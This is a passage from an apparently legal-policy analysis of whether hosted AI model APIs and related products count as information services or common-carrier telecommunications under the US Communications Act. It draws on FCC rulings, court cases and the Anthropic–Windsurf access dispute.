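| Transforming | Repairing internet addresses | Splitting long messages, shrinking photos | Translating or summarising a text |
| Processing | Handling an invitation to talk | Reformatting media for another device | Computing on the 1,200 tokens |
| Retrieving | Fetching a member's address | Collecting a stored message | Fetching an uploaded file |
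| Utilizing | Using assigned numbers and passwords | Replaying videos, opening attachments | Asking questions about an uploaded file |
| Making available | Passing an invitation to a member who is online | Not relied on | Returning the reply |

One verb is enough, and a plain request with no caching and no uploaded files still involves processing and generating.

"Generating" is the verb in the definition that best fits an AI model, but it played no part in either ruling. The Sixth Circuit discussed it briefly in 2025, when explaining why a telephone conversation is not the retrieval of information. Computers, it wrote, "do not 'generate' ideas or thoughts as such". The court's point was that information in the Act means knowledge in some recorded form. It relied on the AT&T decree, whose definition of information included writing, pictures and sounds. A draft email is writing, so it counts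 as information whether or not the model has ideas, and quoting the court's remark against a model provider would probably not help a customer's lawyer.

The court read "capability" broadly, so that a company can offer an information service without processing anything itself. The API would qualify even under the narrower view that the FCC defended in the same case, because the model provider does the processing on its own or rented machines.

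The texting ruling is easier to challenge than the Pulver order. A text usually arrives with the sender's words unchanged, and Public Knowledge had argued that the carriers simply relay messages. The FCC counted splitting a long message into segments as "transforming" it, although in Computer II it had let telephone companies compress signals and divide messages into packets as part of basic service. A court that read the Act for itself might decide that texting is a telecommunications service. That would not help the firm much, because an API request isn't a message that the provider relays to someone else.

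### Load balancing, caching and filtering

The Sixth Circuit did not decide how far the management exception reaches, but it might cover much of what a model provider does, including checking API keys, enforcing usage limits, spreading work among machines, caching, filtering and billing. Peha argues that the exception covers a similar set of broadband functions, including billing, choosing routes, assigning internet addresses, looking up domain names and caching.

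Peha's argument requires a telecommunications service for these functions to support, and he identifies one, the transfer of packets, whereas a model provider's functions support a model. Verizon suggested in the Pulver case that the exception covered Free World Dialup, but the FCC rejected this because Pulver managed no telecommunications system or service. The FCC also considered the exception's origin. The AT&T decree had barred the regional telephone companies from selling information services, and the exception let them keep using computers to improve their own networks. The FCC reasoned that this didn't make the same functions telecommunications when another company offers them separately.

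In the texting case, the carriers did run a telecommunications system, so the FCC had to decide whether the exception applied. Twilio argued that storing and reformatting messages were minor additions to the basic service of delivering them. The FCC replied that the exception is narrow and covers a carrier's internal operations. A function that users regard as essential falls outside the exception, even if it also helps the carrier route messages.

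Of the three functions, load balancing comes closest to the exception, because customers don't see it and it directs traffic. One could argue that the network inside a data centre is a telecommunications "system", since the exception lists systems separately from services and a system needn't be sold to the public. Even if that is right, the exception would remove only load balancing from the information service. The model would still process the prompt and generate the reply, which is what the firm pays for.

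Peha explains that a broadband company caches web pages mainly to cut its own costs. Subscribers don't pay for caching and can't tell whether a page came from a cache. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, decide what to cache and get a lower price for cached tokens, which don't count towards their standard limits. Each of the firm's requests would use 200 input tokens of its allowance instead of 1,200. In 2025 Anthropic also counted a token read from the cache as a tenth of a token against the capacity that customers had reserved. Because Anthropic prices caching separately, it is part of the product, even on Peha's generous reading of the exception.

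Some filters protect the provider's machines, such as a check that blocks a flood of malicious requests, while others limit what customers can do with the model, such as a check for prohibited subjects. Neither kind operates a telecommunications system, so the difference matters little here. It would matter much more if the API were a telecommunications service, because the provider would then want to defend its filters as a reasonable way of managing that service.

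### Whether any transmission is a separate offering

A court might instead find that the provider does transmit something, perhaps because it carries replies over its own fibre between data centres before handing them to the public internet. The court would then have to decide whether the provider offers that transmission separately or only as part of an integrated offering.

In its texting ruling, the FCC considered what customers think they are buying and how the service works in practice. It found that people expect to be able to text someone whose phone is off, and often prefer texting to calling for that reason. It also found that carriers never sold text transmission without storage and processing. Twilio pointed to marketing that described texting simply as sending and receiving messages, but the FCC noted that the same materials also mentioned other features.

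Text messaging was a harder case than an AI API because wireless carriers own the radio networks that carry the texts, and most customers would probably say they buy the service to send messages. The email firm already has broadband and wouldn't buy an AI API to get more of it. The firm also can't buy transmission from the provider without the model.

This approach dates from the years when courts deferred to the FCC's reading of the Act, and a court might apply it differently now. But the Sixth Circuit, which interpreted the Act without deferring to the FCC, still read "offering" in the definition of information service to mean the finished product as the customer sees it.

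Peha argues that broadband and online applications are separate products, and his reasoning also separates broadband from an AI API. Internet standards keep packet transfer separate from applications. An email program needs packet transfer, but packet transfer works without any particular email program. When a subscriber uses Gmail, he argues, Google provides the information service because it stores the messages. On this view, the firm's broadband company may be a common carrier, while the model provider, like Google, provides an information service.

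A cloud company might also sell the firm a private line to its data centre at a separate price. That line could be a telecommunications service, in which case the company would be a common carrier for the line. The model would still be classified separately, because a company is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services.

### "Via telecommunications"

An information service must offer its capability "via telecommunications". Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* argues that this requirement, which used to look like a formality for online services, no longer is one. The group wrote the piece to show that the FCC has no authority over AI, after the Trump administration told the FCC in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to consider whether state AI laws interfere with the agency's work. The piece first describes AI as the "quintessential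 'information service'" but then argues that it is not an information service.

The argument starts from the Sixth Circuit's holding that broadband is an information service. According to Public Knowledge, telecommunications and information services are mutually exclusive, so customers who reach AI over broadband don't reach it via telecommunications. On this argument, AI therefore doesn't meet the definition of an information service. Public Knowledge accepts that the same would be true of every application on the internet.

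The second step is the difficult one. In its 1998 report, the FCC treated telecommunications *services* and information services as mutually exclusive. But the definition of information service uses the word "telecommunications", which means the transmission, whether or not anyone sells it to the public. The FCC also said in the report that information services need a transmission component for users to reach the information.

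The Sixth Circuit quoted that passage and a D.C. Circuit statement that telecommunications "may be a component of an 'information service.'" It said the key was whether broadband companies offer customers "the capability to do more" when they use telecommunications, not whether they use it. It concluded that broadband offers the capability of retrieving information "via telecommunications".

The court found telecommunications inside broadband, and its holding depends on that finding. If broadband contained no telecommunications, it wouldn't meet the definition of an information service, and Public Knowledge would lose the first step of its argument. The argument works only if the Sixth Circuit was right that broadband is an information service but wrong about why. It would also mean that Netflix and Google don't provide information services, though everyone in that case agreed that they do.

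The Pulver order is even more relevant, because Pulver argued that Free World Dialup fit neither category. It said the service couldn't be an information service because Pulver supplied no transmission. The FCC answered that the definition concerns the offering of computing capabilities via telecommunications, "not the offering of telecommunications itself", and that it had never required the same company to provide both. The FCC found the necessary telecommunications in the members' internet connections, the connection to Pulver's server and the internet's backbone.

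Some of those members used cable modems. Two years earlier the FCC had classified cable internet as an information service, and that was still its position, although the ruling was before the courts. The FCC therefore treated a capability as offered "via telecommunications" even when customers reached it over a connection that the FCC considered an information service. The FCC didn't discuss this apparent difficulty, which weakens the order as authority on the exact point, but nothing suggests that the FCC saw a difficulty.

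The order also mentions a change of wording that works against Public Knowledge. Before 1996, the FCC defined enhanced services as those offered over "common carrier transmission facilities". Under that definition, reclassifying broadband might well have removed online services from the category, because the line to the customer would no longer belong to a common carrier. Congress instead wrote "via telecommunications", a phrase the FCC had read as broader well before the Pulver case.

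Public Knowledge has a point that the phrase "via telecommunications" should exclude some things, and it does exclude a model that runs entirely on the customer's own laptop. A hosted model is different because the user's request travels to a data centre. Peha's description of packet transfer closely fits the definition of telecommunications, because the user's computer chooses the contents and destination of each packet and the network must deliver it unaltered. The Sixth Circuit rejected his argument that broadband is a telecommunications service, but on the ground that broadband offers more than this transmission.

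If a court accepted Public Knowledge's argument, hosted AI would be neither an information service nor a telecommunications service. The firm would gain nothing under Title II, because information services already have no Title II duties. The ruling would instead affect the FCC's ancillary authority, which Public Knowledge was trying to rule out. Its other arguments against that authority don't depend on this one.

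The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia also wanted to keep the FCC away from state AI laws, but took the more conventional view. Arizona, California and other states' *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), filed with the FCC that December, calls AI "a classic information service". The states read "via telecommunications" as describing how the information reaches the customer, and say that chatbots and large language models provide information "using telecommunications networks". This reading best fits both the statute and the Sixth Circuit's opinion.

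They are less convincing when they call AI an information service "of long-standing". Their evidence, which includes IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, shows only that the technology is old. The FCC had never classified AI. Computer II, which put time-sharing among the enhanced services in 1980, would have supported their claim better.

The states also treat AI as a single thing, while the Act classifies what a company offers its customers. The states' own examples include self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and shopping sites. A diagnostic model that runs inside a hospital scanner is AI, but nobody is offering it via telecommunications. The same model becomes part of an information service when its maker puts it in a data centre and sells hospitals access to it.

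## Products and features that are hard to classify

The API the email firm uses fits the definition of an information service, because the model processes what the firm sends and returns something new. A lawyer for the firm could still argue otherwise, because parts of the AI business resemble the telephone business, and a few newer products put a model inside an ordinary call or carry messages between AI systems.

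### Capacity sold by the token

Model providers charge by the token, much as utilities charge by the unit, and the price of a token does not depend on what the text is about. Companies that rent out AI chips know even less than model providers about what their customers are doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which studied whether governments could enforce AI rules through these companies, found that they hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. That is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a very large model, but not what data the model is learning from.

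Indifference to content doesn't turn other work into transmission, although a lawyer could argue that a business selling capacity to all comers behaves like a carrier, since telephone companies don't care what their customers say. A copy shop charges by the page and seldom reads what it copies, but it isn't usually thought of as carrying messages. Time-sharing companies let customers run whatever programs they liked, and the FCC still classified their services as unregulated in 1980.

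The comparison is weaker for a model than for a rented chip. A telephone network handles every call the same way, while a model's reply depends on the words in the prompt. In *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, David Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote that telecommunications networks are "merely passive pipes", whereas a model itself produces content.

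Lawrence also found similarities. Companies in both industries build a very expensive facility and can then serve each extra customer cheaply, and the owner of the facility may be able to hold back the businesses that depend on it. Congress might treat these similarities as reasons to write similar rules for AI, but they don't help the firm under the 1996 definitions, which mention neither costs nor market power.

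### The customer's own words and weights

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Suppose the email firm fine-tunes a model on 50,000 of its past replies. The firm now supplies the instructions, the email and much of what makes the drafts sound like the firm's own writing. The lawyer could argue that the provider contributes only machinery, and that all the information is "of the user's choosing".

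Twilio made a similar argument about text messages, and the FCC replied that the capabilities of the service were what mattered.

The same reply is stronger against the email firm. The definition of information service doesn't depend on who owns the information, so someone who stores their own photographs in the cloud is still using an information service. Fine-tuning even adds to the provider's functions, since the provider now has to store the firm's weights as well as compute with them. Telecommunications must also deliver the user's information unchanged, and the firm pays the provider to turn an email into a reply.

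### Text in, text out

A better argument comes from a dispute about long-distance calls. Long-distance companies paid local telephone companies "access charges" to use their networks. AT&T began converting some calls into internet packets, carrying them over its internet backbone and converting them back before delivery. It passed them to the local company over ordinary business lines, which cost less than paying access charges. AT&T asked the FCC to confirm that it owed no access charges on these calls.

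In its 2004 order on *AT&T's Phone-to-Phone IP Telephony Services*, the FCC refused to exempt calls that AT&T carried partly over the internet from access charges. It classified the calls as a telecommunications service because customers got "only voice transmission with no net protocol conversion". A protocol is a set of rules for formatting and sending data, and "net" means that conversions inside the network don't count if they cancel out by the time the call arrives. Customers dialled as usual and paid the usual rates, and AT&T alone decided which calls took the internet route. AT&T argued that internet calling would one day offer much more than transmission, but the FCC classified the service as it existed then. The FCC also feared that an exemption would lead carriers to convert calls just to avoid the charges.

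An API request also goes through conversions that seem to cancel out. The provider's software turns the firm's text into tokens and the tokens into long lists of numbers. The model computes with these, and the software turns the result back into text. If AT&T's calls were telecommunications because voice went in and voice came out, the lawyer could argue that an API request is too, because text goes in and text comes out.

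AT&T's customers heard what the caller had said, but the firm's 400-token reply has different content from its 1,200-token request. The definition of telecommunications requires both form and content to stay the same. A model would meet it only if it repeated each prompt word for word.

### Selling the running of a model apart from the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Hosting companies compete to run the same open-weight model for customers. The host didn't train the model, and the customer could download it and run it elsewhere. The lawyer could therefore argue that the host sells only delivery, which Justice Scalia thought the pizzeria couldn't deny offering.

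The two businesses are separate, but the host doesn't deliver the customer's messages. It stores the weights, loads them onto chips and computes the replies, while broadband companies and other networks carry the requests and answers. Dividing a product into parts yields a telecommunications service only if one part is itself telecommunications that the seller offers to the public for a fee. The weights, computing, filtering and billing can be separated from one another, but none of them carries the customer's message to anyone.

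Model hosting is therefore an information service under both Thomas's and Scalia's approaches in *Brand X*. Their dispute over whether to classify a product as a whole matters only for a product that includes some pure transmission, and the FCC's most useful rulings on such products concern prepaid calling cards.

### Calling cards with something added

To use a prepaid calling card, a person dialled the card company's central switching computer, entered a code and then dialled the number they wanted. AT&T sold cards on which the caller first had to listen to an advertisement from the shop that had sold the card, and it argued that the advertisement made the whole card an information service. On that basis, AT&T did not pay into the universal service fund, through which carriers help to subsidise telephone service, and it said this had "saved" it $160 million since 1999.

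In *AT&T Corp. Petition for Declaratory Ruling Regarding Enhanced Prepaid Calling Card Services* (2005), the FCC rejected AT&T's argument that playing advertisements to callers made its prepaid calling cards an information service, and ordered the company to pay what it owed. The FCC reasoned that AT&T wasn't "offering" a capability to hear advertisements, since its packaging didn't mention them and callers couldn't avoid them.

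The FCC also called the advertisement an "adjunct-to-basic" feature, its term for something that may literally fit the definition of an enhanced or information service but is only "incidental" to a telephone service and doesn't alter that service's fundamental character. AT&T pointed to Talking Yellow Pages, which also played recorded advertisements and which the FCC had placed in the information category. But callers to Talking Yellow Pages interacted with stored information by picking categories such as restaurants or stores, while AT&T's callers only had to wait for the advertisement to finish.

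AT&T had by then added a menu to some cards that let callers hear sports, weather or restaurant information instead of making a call. These callers did interact with stored information, but the FCC still classified the calls as a telecommunications service in *Regulation of Prepaid Calling Card Services* (2006). It found no "functional integration" between the calls and the other features, because the caller could use only one at a time and the calls worked without the other features. Packaging them together didn't change the category of the calls, even if the other features were information services.

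The commissioners thought this was an easy case, although they admitted that the law on menu cards had been unclear. A court today would give weight to their reasoning in the two rulings, which seems sound because it keeps a carrier from escaping its duties by attaching something trivial to a call. The reasoning applies easily to AI. A telephone company that adds a chatbot to its menu is still a carrier for the calls, and a model provider that starts selling telephone calls becomes a carrier for the calls but not for the model.

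Calls to machines, such as a bank's automated line, are telecommunications, so one could argue that it shouldn't matter that the firm's API request ends at a model. The 2005 ruling also answers this argument.

Whether a request ends at a person or a machine doesn't matter to the company that carries it, but a model provider owns the machine at the end. In a 2003 petition, AT&T argued that its switching computer was an endpoint because it communicated with the caller, which would have divided each call in two. The FCC disagreed because the caller was trying to reach a person and the computer was only a stop on the way. But in its 2006 rules on reporting calls, the FCC said that if a caller never tried to reach anyone else, the computer's own number should count as the number called. A model provider resembles the computer in the second case, because the customer's request goes no further than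 the model.

### Six products

Neither a court nor the FCC has classified any of these products, so the classifications in this table are inferences from the definitions and the FCC's rulings.

| Product | Likely category | Main reason | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model API | Information service | The model processes the prompt and generates a reply | The provider also carries customers' messages unchanged to other people, and then only for that part |
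| Hosting of open-weight models | Information service | The host stores the weights and computes with them | The host also sells a private line to its data centre, and then only for the line |
| Router that forwards requests to other companies' models | Probably information service | Customers pay for access to models through one account | Customers name the model, have their own accounts with its provider and pay the router only to pass requests on unchanged |
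| Voice agent answering a telephone number | Information service for the agent, telecommunications service for the call | The agent is the party that the caller reaches | The agent's company also sells calls between people, and then only for those calls |
| Live translation inside a carrier's call | Telecommunications service for the call, information service for the translation | The call works without the translation, and the translation changes the words | The carrier sells only translated calls |
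| Relay for messages between AI agents | Uncertain, but information service under the FCC's texting ruling | The relay stores messages and may reformat them | The relay forwards messages at once and unchanged to a recipient the sender names |

Live translation includes a telecommunications service, the call itself. Of the other products, the relay comes closest to being one, followed by a router that only passes requests on. Calls that include AI matter most in practice, because carriers have begun to offer them.

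### AI inside a telephone call

In *America's Best Network Unleashes Another World First* (2026), T-Mobile announced a trial of live translation on calls in its US network. Registration opened in February 2026. By May some customers were using the feature free of charge, in more than 80 languages, according to Droid Life's *T-Mobile Live Translation Beta is Now Live* (2026). The customer enters a short code during the call. The translation runs in the network, not on the handset, so it works even on basic phones, and only one of the two people needs to be on T-Mobile.

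According to T-Mobile's support page *Live Translation*, each person first hears the other's own voice, which fades into the background when the translation begins. The system waits for a complete thought before translating, so that it doesn't have to guess word by word.

T-Mobile's translation feature is hard to classify as telecommunications. It would qualify if the company's promise to customers, "What you say is what they hear", were an accurate legal description. But in Computer II, converting a message from one character code to another was enough to make a service enhanced, and turning Spanish into English changes the message much more. T-Mobile itself warns that it doesn't guarantee the translations' accuracy.

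The translation is also not incidental to the call, unlike the advertisement on the calling card. A person who enters the code wants the translation and may find the call useless without it. The management exception doesn't apply either, because under the FCC's texting ruling it doesn't cover functions that are essential to users.

The harder question is whether the translation makes the call itself an information service. A carrier could make a fair case that it does, because the translation runs during the call and can't exist without it, whereas the menu card's features worked one at a time. In the texting ruling, the FCC treated transmission as part of an information service when the processing was "inextricably intertwined" with it.

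But a T-Mobile customer can switch the translation off in the middle of a call, the original voice still comes through, and the same line makes ordinary calls. If entering a code turned a call into an information service, a carrier could avoid its Title II duties on individual calls, which is close to what the FCC refused to allow in the calling-card cases. The Sixth Circuit likewise treated voicemail and call menus as extras that don't change how the call is classified. The better view is that the call remains a telecommunications service and the translation is a separate information service. T-Mobile would then have to connect the calls of a business it disliked, but communications law would not require it to translate them.

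How T-Mobile sells the translation could affect its classification. The company's February announcement called AI "a core capability rather than an add-on", which suggests one integrated product. Its product page, *America's Best Network speaks your language*, says customers can add the service to their line when it launches, which suggests a separate product. If T-Mobile passed every call through the model, with no way to turn it off, the argument for a single information service would be much stronger.

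European carriers are doing similar things, although US law doesn't govern them there. *Deutsche Telekom reimagines phone calls with AI embedded in the network* (Fulde) describes an assistant that offers translation, call summaries and help during a call. *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network* (de Looper, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's work with OpenAI had moved from pilot to production and included AI in live calls. In the United States, a call summary would probably be an information service, as voicemail is, because the customer gets a stored record to read later.

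Some AI inside a network should still be classified as telecommunications. Vodafone and Ericsson tested noise cancellation alongside translation, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone, Ericsson test AI instant language translation feature*. Removing traffic noise leaves the caller's words unchanged, so it resembles the error correction that the FCC allowed as part of basic service. That would change if the system began filling in inaudible words with predicted ones.

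The management exception should also cover a model that helps a carrier run its network. According to the lawyers Bonner and Tate, the FCC asked in 2025 how carriers use AI tools to improve service and use the airwaves efficiently. Customers never deal with a model that divides up radio capacity, and its only purpose is to help carry their calls.

### Voice agents

A voice agent is a model that talks on the telephone. Suppose a dental practice hires a software company's agent to answer its number and book appointments. The telephone company carries the patient's words unchanged to the number the patient dialled, so it is a common carrier for the call. The software company answers the call on the dentist's behalf. Its agent interprets the patient's speech, looks up available appointments and generates replies, which is far more than Talking Yellow Pages did.

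The classification is less clear if the telephone company supplies the agent. *Tired of Screening Spam Calls?* (Markus, 2025) describes a "digital receptionist" that AT&T has been testing with selected customers. The agent answers a call, asks who is calling and why, and decides whether the call meets the customer's criteria. It may take a message or hang up. If it puts the call through, it drops off the line. Calls from trusted numbers can skip it.

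The receptionist is more like the menu card than live translation, because the receptionist and the conversation between the two people happen one after the other. The conversation is an ordinary call. The receptionist's message-taking is an information service, like voicemail. AT&T might argue that the screening merely helps to direct calls, as call forwarding does, and is therefore an adjunct to its telephone service. That argument would fit a simple list of blocked numbers better than a model that holds a conversation and draws conclusions from it.

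A voice-agent company could also become a carrier by adding calls between people. If it charged the public for connecting calls to any number they chose, it would be a carrier for those calls. An agent that transfers a patient to the dentist's own receptionist probably wouldn't make the company a carrier, since the transfer is a small part of answering the dentist's calls. In the calling-card case, AT&T argued that a mixture of telecommunications and information services counts as an information service, because the FCC had once let it add outbound calling to its interactive voice and data services. The FCC answered that it had approved that arrangement because the underlying telephone service stayed regulated and available to other carriers.

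Voice agents may also weaken the Sixth Circuit's reasoning about telephones, which depends partly on callers usually reaching a person. If machines that look up information and compose answers handled a large share of calls, it would be harder to explain why a broadband line offers a capability for retrieving information but a telephone line doesn't.

### Routers and relays

A router gives the email firm one account for using models from many companies. It forwards the firm's requests to a model provider and passes back the replies. Unlike Pulver's server, which dropped out once two members had connected, the router stays in the path and handles every request and reply. Renting all its network connections doesn't rule out classifying it as a telecommunications service, since such a service can use anyone's facilities.

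The main difficulty is identifying what the customer is buying. A routing service that buys tokens from model providers and resells them is selling the models' replies, and a court would probably treat it like any other seller of a model API. If the service picks the model, by price or speed, the customer also hasn't specified the destination, unlike a caller to a toll-free number, who may not know which call centre will answer but does know which company.

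Suppose instead that the firm has its own account with the model provider, names the model it wants and pays the router a small fee for forwarding. This is much more like transmission. The classification could then depend on the format of the request, because model providers don't all accept the same format and routers can translate between them. The FCC has counted three kinds of protocol processing as part of basic service: exchanges between a user and the network itself, conversions that keep old equipment working when a carrier introduces new basic technology, and conversions that cancel out inside the network. Converting the firm's request into the provider's format fits none of these, because the provider receives the request in a different form from the one the firm sent.

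A router that forwarded requests unchanged would avoid that problem, but it would still be an information service under the Sixth Circuit's reading of "capability" because, like broadband, it would do little more than let customers retrieve information from other companies' computers. It would have a real chance of being a carrier in a court that preferred the FCC's 2024 view, under which a company that only carries data to and from an information service does not itself provide one.

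Of these products, a relay between AI agents is the most like the telegraph. An agent here is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks for its owner. Two companies' agents may need to exchange messages, for example to agree on a delivery date, and the relay delivers them for a fee without writing any of the content. It makes no difference that a model composed a message, because the message is still the information the sender chose to send. The owner is presumably the user even if the agent picks the recipient, just as a business is the user when its telephone system dials automatically.

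The FCC's texting ruling is the main obstacle to classifying an agent relay as a telecommunications service. In classifying texting as an information service, the FCC relied on the fact that carriers store undelivered texts, which it compared with email, and reformat messages that pass between email and texting. An agent relay will probably need to do both, since the receiving agent may be busy or offline and may expect a different format. If the relay also keeps a directory of agents and what they can do, the Pulver ruling also supports classifying it as an information service.

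A relay could avoid most of this by passing messages on immediately and unaltered to an address the sender supplies, and by reporting a failure if the recipient is unavailable. Its operator would probably prefer not to, because customers value storage and the change would bring common-carrier duties. But a court might impose those duties even on a relay that stores messages. A judge who disagreed with the texting ruling, and found that holding a text until a phone is switched on merely helps to deliver it, would have to say the same of a relay that holds an agent's message for a few minutes. The relay would then be a common carrier and would have to serve its customers' agents without unreasonable discrimination, while the companies supplying the models behind those agents would remain free to choose their customers.

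## What Title II would require of a model provider

A hosted AI API is probably an information service, because the provider writes a reply rather than carrying someone else's message. If a court held otherwise, the provider would be a common carrier for the API, and the software firm whose account was closed could use Title II against it.

### The duties

Title 47, §201 of the U.S. Code requires a carrier to provide service "upon reasonable request" and to keep its charges and practices "just and reasonable". A contract that lets a model provider close an account would no longer be enough to justify closing it.

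Section 202 (47 U.S.C. § 202) forbids unreasonable discrimination in "charges, practices, classifications, regulations, facilities, or services", so a customer could complain about slow answers or low usage limits as well as high prices. A carrier that knowingly violates the section forfeits $6,000 for each offence and $300 for each day it continues, a small sum for a large AI company. The FCC can seek much larger fines under another part of the Act.

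Customers enforce these duties by complaining to the FCC under section 208 or by suing for damages in federal court. This can take years, as it did in the D.C. Circuit case *Orloff v. Federal Communications Commission* (2003). Jacqueline Orloff, a Verizon Wireless customer near Cleveland, sued in February 2000 because other customers had got better deals. The trial court put the case on hold and sent it to the FCC, where she filed a section 208 complaint. The FCC ruled against her in 2002, and the appeals court upheld that decision in December 2003. A firm whose product stops working without the model could go out of business long before a dispute like this ended.

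Section 214, *Extension of lines or discontinuance of service* in the U.S. Code, requires a carrier to get a certificate from the FCC before it operates a new line, and another before it can "discontinue, reduce, or impair service to a community". Congress told the FCC in 1996 to exempt carriers from the requirement when they extend their lines, so a model provider would have more trouble with the rule on ending service. Providers regularly retire old models, and a customer could argue that this discontinues a service. The provider would answer that the section exempts replacements that don't impair quality, and that its new model is better. A firm that has spent months adapting its prompts to the old model might disagree, and section 214 lets "any party in interest" ask a court to stop an unauthorised withdrawal. The section probably wouldn't help a single firm whose account was closed,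 since it covers service to communities.

Section 222 requires carriers to protect customers' information and restricts what they may do with it. For a model provider, this would include records of how much each customer uses the API, and when. A provider that also sells its own coding tool could learn from those records which rival tools are growing, and section 222 would limit that use. It makes an exception for preventing fraudulent, abusive or unlawful use. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model to study attempts to get round its safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The exception would probably cover this retention.

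### Which duties the FCC could waive

The FCC can lift many of these duties, and sometimes must. Under 47 U.S.C. § 160, *Competition in provision of telecommunications service*, it "shall forbear" from applying a provision if enforcement isn't needed to keep the carrier's charges and practices just, reasonable and free of unreasonable discrimination, enforcement isn't needed to protect consumers, and forbearance is consistent with the public interest. A finding that forbearance will promote competition can satisfy the last condition. If a carrier requests forbearance and the FCC doesn't deny the request within a year, which it can extend by 90 days, the request is granted automatically.

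Sections 201 and 202 are the hardest to waive because the first condition repeats what they require. Mobile telephone service is the best guide to what would happen. In 1994 the FCC used a similar power to free mobile carriers from section 203, which makes carriers file their prices and wait up to 120 days before changing them, but it never exempted them from sections 201 and 202. When the FCC put broadband under Title II in 2015, it again dropped price filing and kept sections 201, 202, 208 and 222. If the FCC reclassified AI, it would probably do much the same, since advance filing would hardly work for companies that change their models and prices every few months.

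The FCC would have more freedom in deciding whether to forbear than in classifying the service. Section 160 expressly leaves the three findings to the agency, and *Loper Bright* gave "reasonable" as an example of a word Congress uses to leave an agency flexibility. If courts held that the API is a telecommunications service, the FCC would therefore largely decide which Title II requirements apply to it.

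However, a trial court could be the first to rule that a model provider is a common carrier, perhaps in a dispute over a closed account. The FCC would not yet have waived any Title II requirements for AI. The ruling would bind only the parties, but that provider would be subject to all of Title II, including the requirement to file its prices, until the FCC acted.

### How courts test for discrimination

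Section 202 forbids only *unreasonable* discrimination, so a customer can't win just by showing that someone else got a better deal. Courts ask whether the services are alike, whether the carrier treats the customers differently, and whether the difference is reasonable. In *Competitive Telecommunications Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit applied this test to packages of services that AT&T had negotiated with large businesses. Each package cost less than its parts bought separately, and AT&T's rivals argued that this was an illegal discount for big customers.

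Services are alike if customers think they do the same job and choose between them only on cost. The court held that AT&T couldn't make a package different just by adding a free extra, because this amounts to a discount. But AT&T, not the customer, decided which lines and equipment the packages used, and some businesses didn't want to give up that control. The court therefore accepted that the packages were a different service from their parts. It also accepted that the packages were different from each other, since American Express and other buyers swore that nobody else's package would suit them. A carrier can avoid unlawful discrimination by offering a negotiated deal to any customer who wants it on the same terms.

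Whether a difference is reasonable depends heavily on competition. Verizon's salespeople gave free minutes or cheaper phones to customers who haggled, and the FCC agreed with Orloff that this treated similar customers differently. It found the practice reasonable because five companies with their own networks were competing in Cleveland and none was dominant. The D.C. Circuit accepted this but quoted the FCC's view that the result could be different in a less competitive market. Even in a competitive market, mobile carriers couldn't refuse a segment of the public whose business was of the "type normally accepted", or turn people away because of race or income.

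### Windsurf

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposal for rules on model providers, uses a dispute between Anthropic and Windsurf as its case study. Windsurf makes a tool that writes software using other companies' AI models, and in 2025 it recommended Anthropic's Claude. That April, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, began talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and on May 5 the press reported a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access to Claude 3 models within five days.

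Windsurf announced this on June 3 in a statement now on its later owner's website, Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf complained of "less than a week of notice" and the loss of nearly all its direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, and said it had always been willing to pay. It bought some capacity from other companies that host Claude, and its free users could use the Claude 3 models only through their own Anthropic accounts.

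An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing resources, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025).

If Anthropic had been a common carrier, Windsurf would have had little trouble showing that the services were alike, because it bought the same models as other coding tools for the same purpose. Anthropic might have compared a negotiated capacity deal to AT&T's custom packages, but AT&T's customers wanted different mixes of services, while coding tools mostly want different amounts of the same service.

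The difference in treatment was also fairly clear. The American Bazaar contrasted Windsurf, which had no direct access to Claude 4 at launch, with competing tools such as Cursor and Devin.

At the third step, Anthropic's shortage of capacity would be a stronger justification than Windsurf's possible sale to OpenAI. A carrier that runs short of capacity has to ration it, and it may be reasonable to put established customers first. But Windsurf was an established customer, and its possible sale didn't increase the capacity it was using. Anthropic would have had to show that it was applying the same rule to everyone else. Later events make the ownership explanation more likely. The OpenAI deal collapsed, Cognition bought Windsurf in mid-July, and by July 16 all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. But Anthropic may simply have had more capacity by then, since Kaplan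 had said it was adding some.

The other reason, not wanting to supply a rival, makes sense for an ordinary business. A carrier that gave it would come close to admitting a violation, since even AT&T had to sell transmission to rival computer firms under Computer II. The reason would be weaker still because OpenAI had not yet bought Windsurf.

Anthropic's best defence would be that it faces competition. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Windsurf responded to the cut by offering its users a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Windsurf lost most of its supply and some of its users left for competitors, whereas Orloff had only missed out on a discount. The D.C. Circuit treated refusing customers more strictly than haggling with them. Windsurf would probably have won, and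 the short notice would have helped its case.

Windsurf might not have won in time. Its direct access to Claude returned about six weeks after it published its complaint, while Orloff's case took almost four years.

### Price tiers and terms against competitors

Title II would allow most differences in price. Model providers sell faster processing at a premium, and some charge less for requests that can wait several hours. The slower service has a real drawback, like AT&T's packages, so a court could find that it is a different service. Even if the two services were alike, a provider could justify the price difference by the cost of keeping machines free for urgent requests. Ramzanali and Rajan, who want strict limits on discrimination, would also allow price tiers that don't discriminate unreasonably.

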